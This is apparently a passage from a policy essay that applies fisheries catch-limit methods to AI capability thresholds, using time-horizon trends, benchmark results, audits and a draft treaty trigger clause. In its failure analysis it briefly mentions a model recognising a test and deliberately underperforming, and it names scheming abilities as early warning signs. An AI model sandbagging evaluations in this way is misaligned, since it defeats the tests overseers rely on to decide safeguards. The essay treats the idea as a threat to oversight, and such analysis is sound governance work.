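Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and do not want companies to use them as a strict rule. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think this makes it harder for a company to wait until it has seen its own results to decide what risk is acceptable, although the company might still be tempted to produce low risk estimates. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable.

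A default could also be based on experience. ICES often sets a biomass limit at the lowest spawning biomass on record, because the stock has survived that level before. The equivalent for AI would be a threshold just above the most capable model that many people have used without a catastrophe. This requires no theory of harm, but a model's users may need months or years to discover the most damaging things it can do.

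### Testing a threshold against the speed of progress

Scientists can test a fishing rule on a simulated stock because they decide how that stock responds to fishing. Nobody can yet confidently simulate the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous. But a threshold also has to give enough warning, and researchers can test whether it does if they know how fast AI abilities grow and how large the measurement errors may be.

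METR measures growth with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts the length in hours that a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If this pace continues, the horizon after t months will be 2^(t/3.6) times as long:

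| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon | From 27 hours to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 2,700 hours |

If AI thresholds were reviewed every two years, the schedule ICES uses for slow-growing stocks, models could go from a hundredth of a threshold to the threshold between reviews. California's law requires yearly recommendations, each of which would follow a roughly tenfold rise. In the EU, the Commission can change its compute threshold more quickly, but the three to six months for objections allow a further rise of 1.8 to 3.2 times.

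The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would mean that the horizons grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 each year. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

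Growth may also be slower in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, both at an 80% success rate. An extrapolation for September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, reviews could be less frequent for dangers that depend on long, messy projects, but attacks whose success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer, are more like the benchmark tasks.

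Growth and measurement error together determine how far below the danger level a trigger has to be:

trigger = danger level / (growth before the response takes effect × measurement error)

Suppose governments want no model to reach a horizon of 400 hours without strong safeguards. A developer needs one month to respond after a test, and the test could be wrong by a factor of 2.3:

| Time between tests | Growth before the response takes effect | Trigger |
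|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5-fold | 118 hours |
| 3 months | 2.2-fold | 81 hours |
| 1 year | 12-fold | 14 hours |

With yearly tests, the trigger would be well below what public models can already do. The fisheries principle that poor knowledge calls for more caution therefore applies to AI thresholds too, as does risk equivalence, since better monitoring allows a higher limit. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) supports the principle with a fisheries model that accounts for measurement error. In that model, greater uncertainty led to smaller optimal harvests under most conditions.

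The 400-hour figure is invented, and no calculation of this kind can show whether it is right. A fisheries simulation has a similar weakness if scientists guess the steepness wrongly, but they can at least base their value on stocks that have already declined.

### Monitoring with tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. A threshold of 80% would have looked remote in March. Eight months later, whether the model had passed it depended on which setup the foundation used.

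According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. In September, an earlier version of Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The amount of reasoning also mattered, as the score with the standard setup was only 38.6% at medium effort.

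In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to the software around the model. That is a reasonable objection when comparing models, but the higher score is the better guide for a safety threshold, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the software that gets the most out of it.

METR's own tasks have also nearly stopped being useful for measuring the best models. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 13 months. Few tasks were long enough to tell the best models apart, so METR added longer ones in November.

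*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A large AI company can afford that, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, the best public models would go from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month, probably before the specialists had finished.

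Tasks that need judgement are harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold based on coding tasks alone could overstate how close models are to replacing a whole research team.

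Monitors also need access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for this acceleration is a doubling, so the range extends both below and above it. FAO warned of the same problem for fish stocks with scarce data.

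Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors see confidential material under strict security and publish a version of their findings that protects it. They describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. A treaty could require enhanced monitoring today, but inspectors could not yet carry out the most reliable form of it.

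### Revision when a mistake may be permanent

A fish stock usually recovers if fishing stops, although orange roughy may need many decades. Harm from AI may not be reversible in this way. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, so a pause in development would stop the next model but leave the published one available.

This also limits what regulators can learn. Much of what scientists know about biomass limits comes from overfished stocks. Governments cannot wait for several AI catastrophes to see where the limit should have been, so they would have to learn from near misses and weaker signs. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, recommends tracking the abilities a model would need to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. Each ability could set off an early warning, much like the staged catch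 triggers in the Coral Sea.

If nobody revises a capability threshold, it becomes more restrictive in practice as models improve, as the krill trigger did when catches grew. An unrevised compute threshold becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. Parties that expect talks to stall are therefore safer with a capability threshold, but they should also expect strong pressure to raise it as soon as it starts to delay somebody's model.

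An expiry date can help if it ends a permission, unlike the one on the krill subarea limits, which ended a restriction. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If a developer's permission to use a powerful model depends on such a finding, it has a reason to ask for the next review.

### Doubts about early numbers

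*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no good scale of ability. A degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but a small gain on a benchmark can reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. Scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Time horizons are measured in hours, but they have a related problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

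A threshold only needs to show whether a model is above or below a line, so it can work with a scale that only ranks models. Safety margins need a scale with equal steps, because "a fifth of the danger level" means little without them. Lewis's criticism therefore weakens the margins calculated above more than it weakens the idea of a trigger.

AEI (2024), an American think tank, argues that risk frameworks built on the precautionary principle suit large language models poorly, and that governments should regulate particular uses. Its case is stronger for AI than for fish in one respect, because fishing at 75% of FMSY gives up only a few per cent of the catch, while nobody has a comparable estimate of what society would lose if AI progress slowed by a quarter. But rules for particular uses come too late for a danger that arises during training or inside the AI company.

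Other critics doubt that companies will ever tighten their own thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* calls company frameworks a welcome first step but insufficient without external accountability. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts them with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where outside bodies inspect initially and then repeatedly. It found that in AI, a "loosely defined state or condition" may lead to an equally loose response. The EU and California have since added some legal duties, but companies still write their own capability thresholds. Their record is mixed, since Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy.

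The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted several groups to set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and authorities can enforce. They were divided on the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Some doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool at all, and the survey may have understated this view because it included no direct question about it.

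### A provisional trigger clause

The following clause illustrates how an international agreement on AI training might apply the fisheries procedure. An inspectorate would run the tests, and an independent scientific panel would advise on the number.

1. **Notice.** A developer shall notify the inspectorate 30 days before any training that will use more than 10^25 operations in total, including reinforcement learning.
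2. **Starting value.** The provisional trigger is a time horizon of 40 hours. A model reaches it when there is at least a one-in-five chance that its true horizon is 40 hours or more, using the test setup that gives the highest result.
3. **Response.** The developer shall then stop training the model within 72 hours and use it only for safety tests until the inspectorate accepts the safeguards. Acceptance lapses after six months, or earlier if the model or its safeguards change substantially.
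4. **Monitoring.** Inspectors shall test each notified model at least every 30 days, during training and afterwards, and shall see any relevant evidence that the developer withholds from the public. The developer shall report serious incidents within five days.
5. **Review.** The panel shall review the trigger every three months, and the parties may change it by a two-thirds vote. If they do not agree, it stays the same. If a party withholds test results, the trigger for its developers falls by 20% at each review until it supplies them.
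6. **Evidence for loosening.** The parties may raise the trigger by up to 20% at a review if two independent teams with full access find that models at that level give no significant help with a listed set of catastrophic harms, and if developers have reported no serious incident for six months.
7. **Evidence for tightening.** The trigger shall fall by at least 40% if one team shows that a model below it gives such help, or if such a model causes a serious incident.

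The threshold of 40 hours, a normal working week, is slightly above the best public result. Like ICES's use of the lowest recorded biomass, it is based on the limit of what has been observed, and no evidence connects it to a particular harm. The one-in-five rule gives developers a reason to measure precisely. If tests put a model at 27 hours with a 95% range of 15 to 49, the chance that it has reached 40 is about 10%, and the developer may continue. If the estimate is the same but the range is 8 to 88 hours, the chance is about 26%, and the developer must stop.

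The unequal steps in the last two items come from Caddy's proposal for fishing quotas. Four increases of 20% would bring the trigger to 83 hours after a year, while the best models would reach about 270 hours if the current trend continued. Most leading models would therefore need the inspectorate's approval. This is intended, but the inspectorate would need a large staff.

### How the clause could fail

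Governments might never agree to the starting value. If the trend continues, public models will reach 40 hours in about two months, and unreleased ones may have done so already. CCAMLR's members accepted the krill trigger when it did not restrict their fishing. AI negotiators could also avoid immediate restrictions by setting their trigger at 270 hours, but it would then take effect in about a year, perhaps before the inspectors had been hired.

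The trigger could also measure the wrong ability. A model with a short horizon on software tasks might still give someone the one piece of advice they need to make a pathogen. The parties would need a separate trigger, with its own tests, for each danger. Developers might also train models in ways that keep the measured horizon low while other abilities grow.

Item 2 depends on inspectors finding the best test setup. In September, Astra's results differed by 37 percentage points between two setups, and OpenAI knew its own model better than any inspector would. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would undermine the clause even more, because every further test would support the same wrong conclusion.

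As training becomes more efficient, some developers of powerful models would stay below the figure in item 1 and never have to give notice. The clause does not lower the figure automatically to account for this, although the parties could add a rule that does. Countries outside the agreement could also keep training while members paused, which would give members a strong reason to leave.

Tightening may be the weakest part. A single cut of 40% would bring the trigger down to 24 hours, below what public models can already do, so every leading company would have to restrict a product already in use. Companies and their governments would have good reason to dispute the evidence, as China did when other members said that concentrated krill fishing was harmful. The clause makes the cut compulsory, but someone still has to decide whether one team has "shown" that a model helps with a catastrophic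 harm. If that decision takes six months, models' time horizons could more than triple before the cut takes effect.
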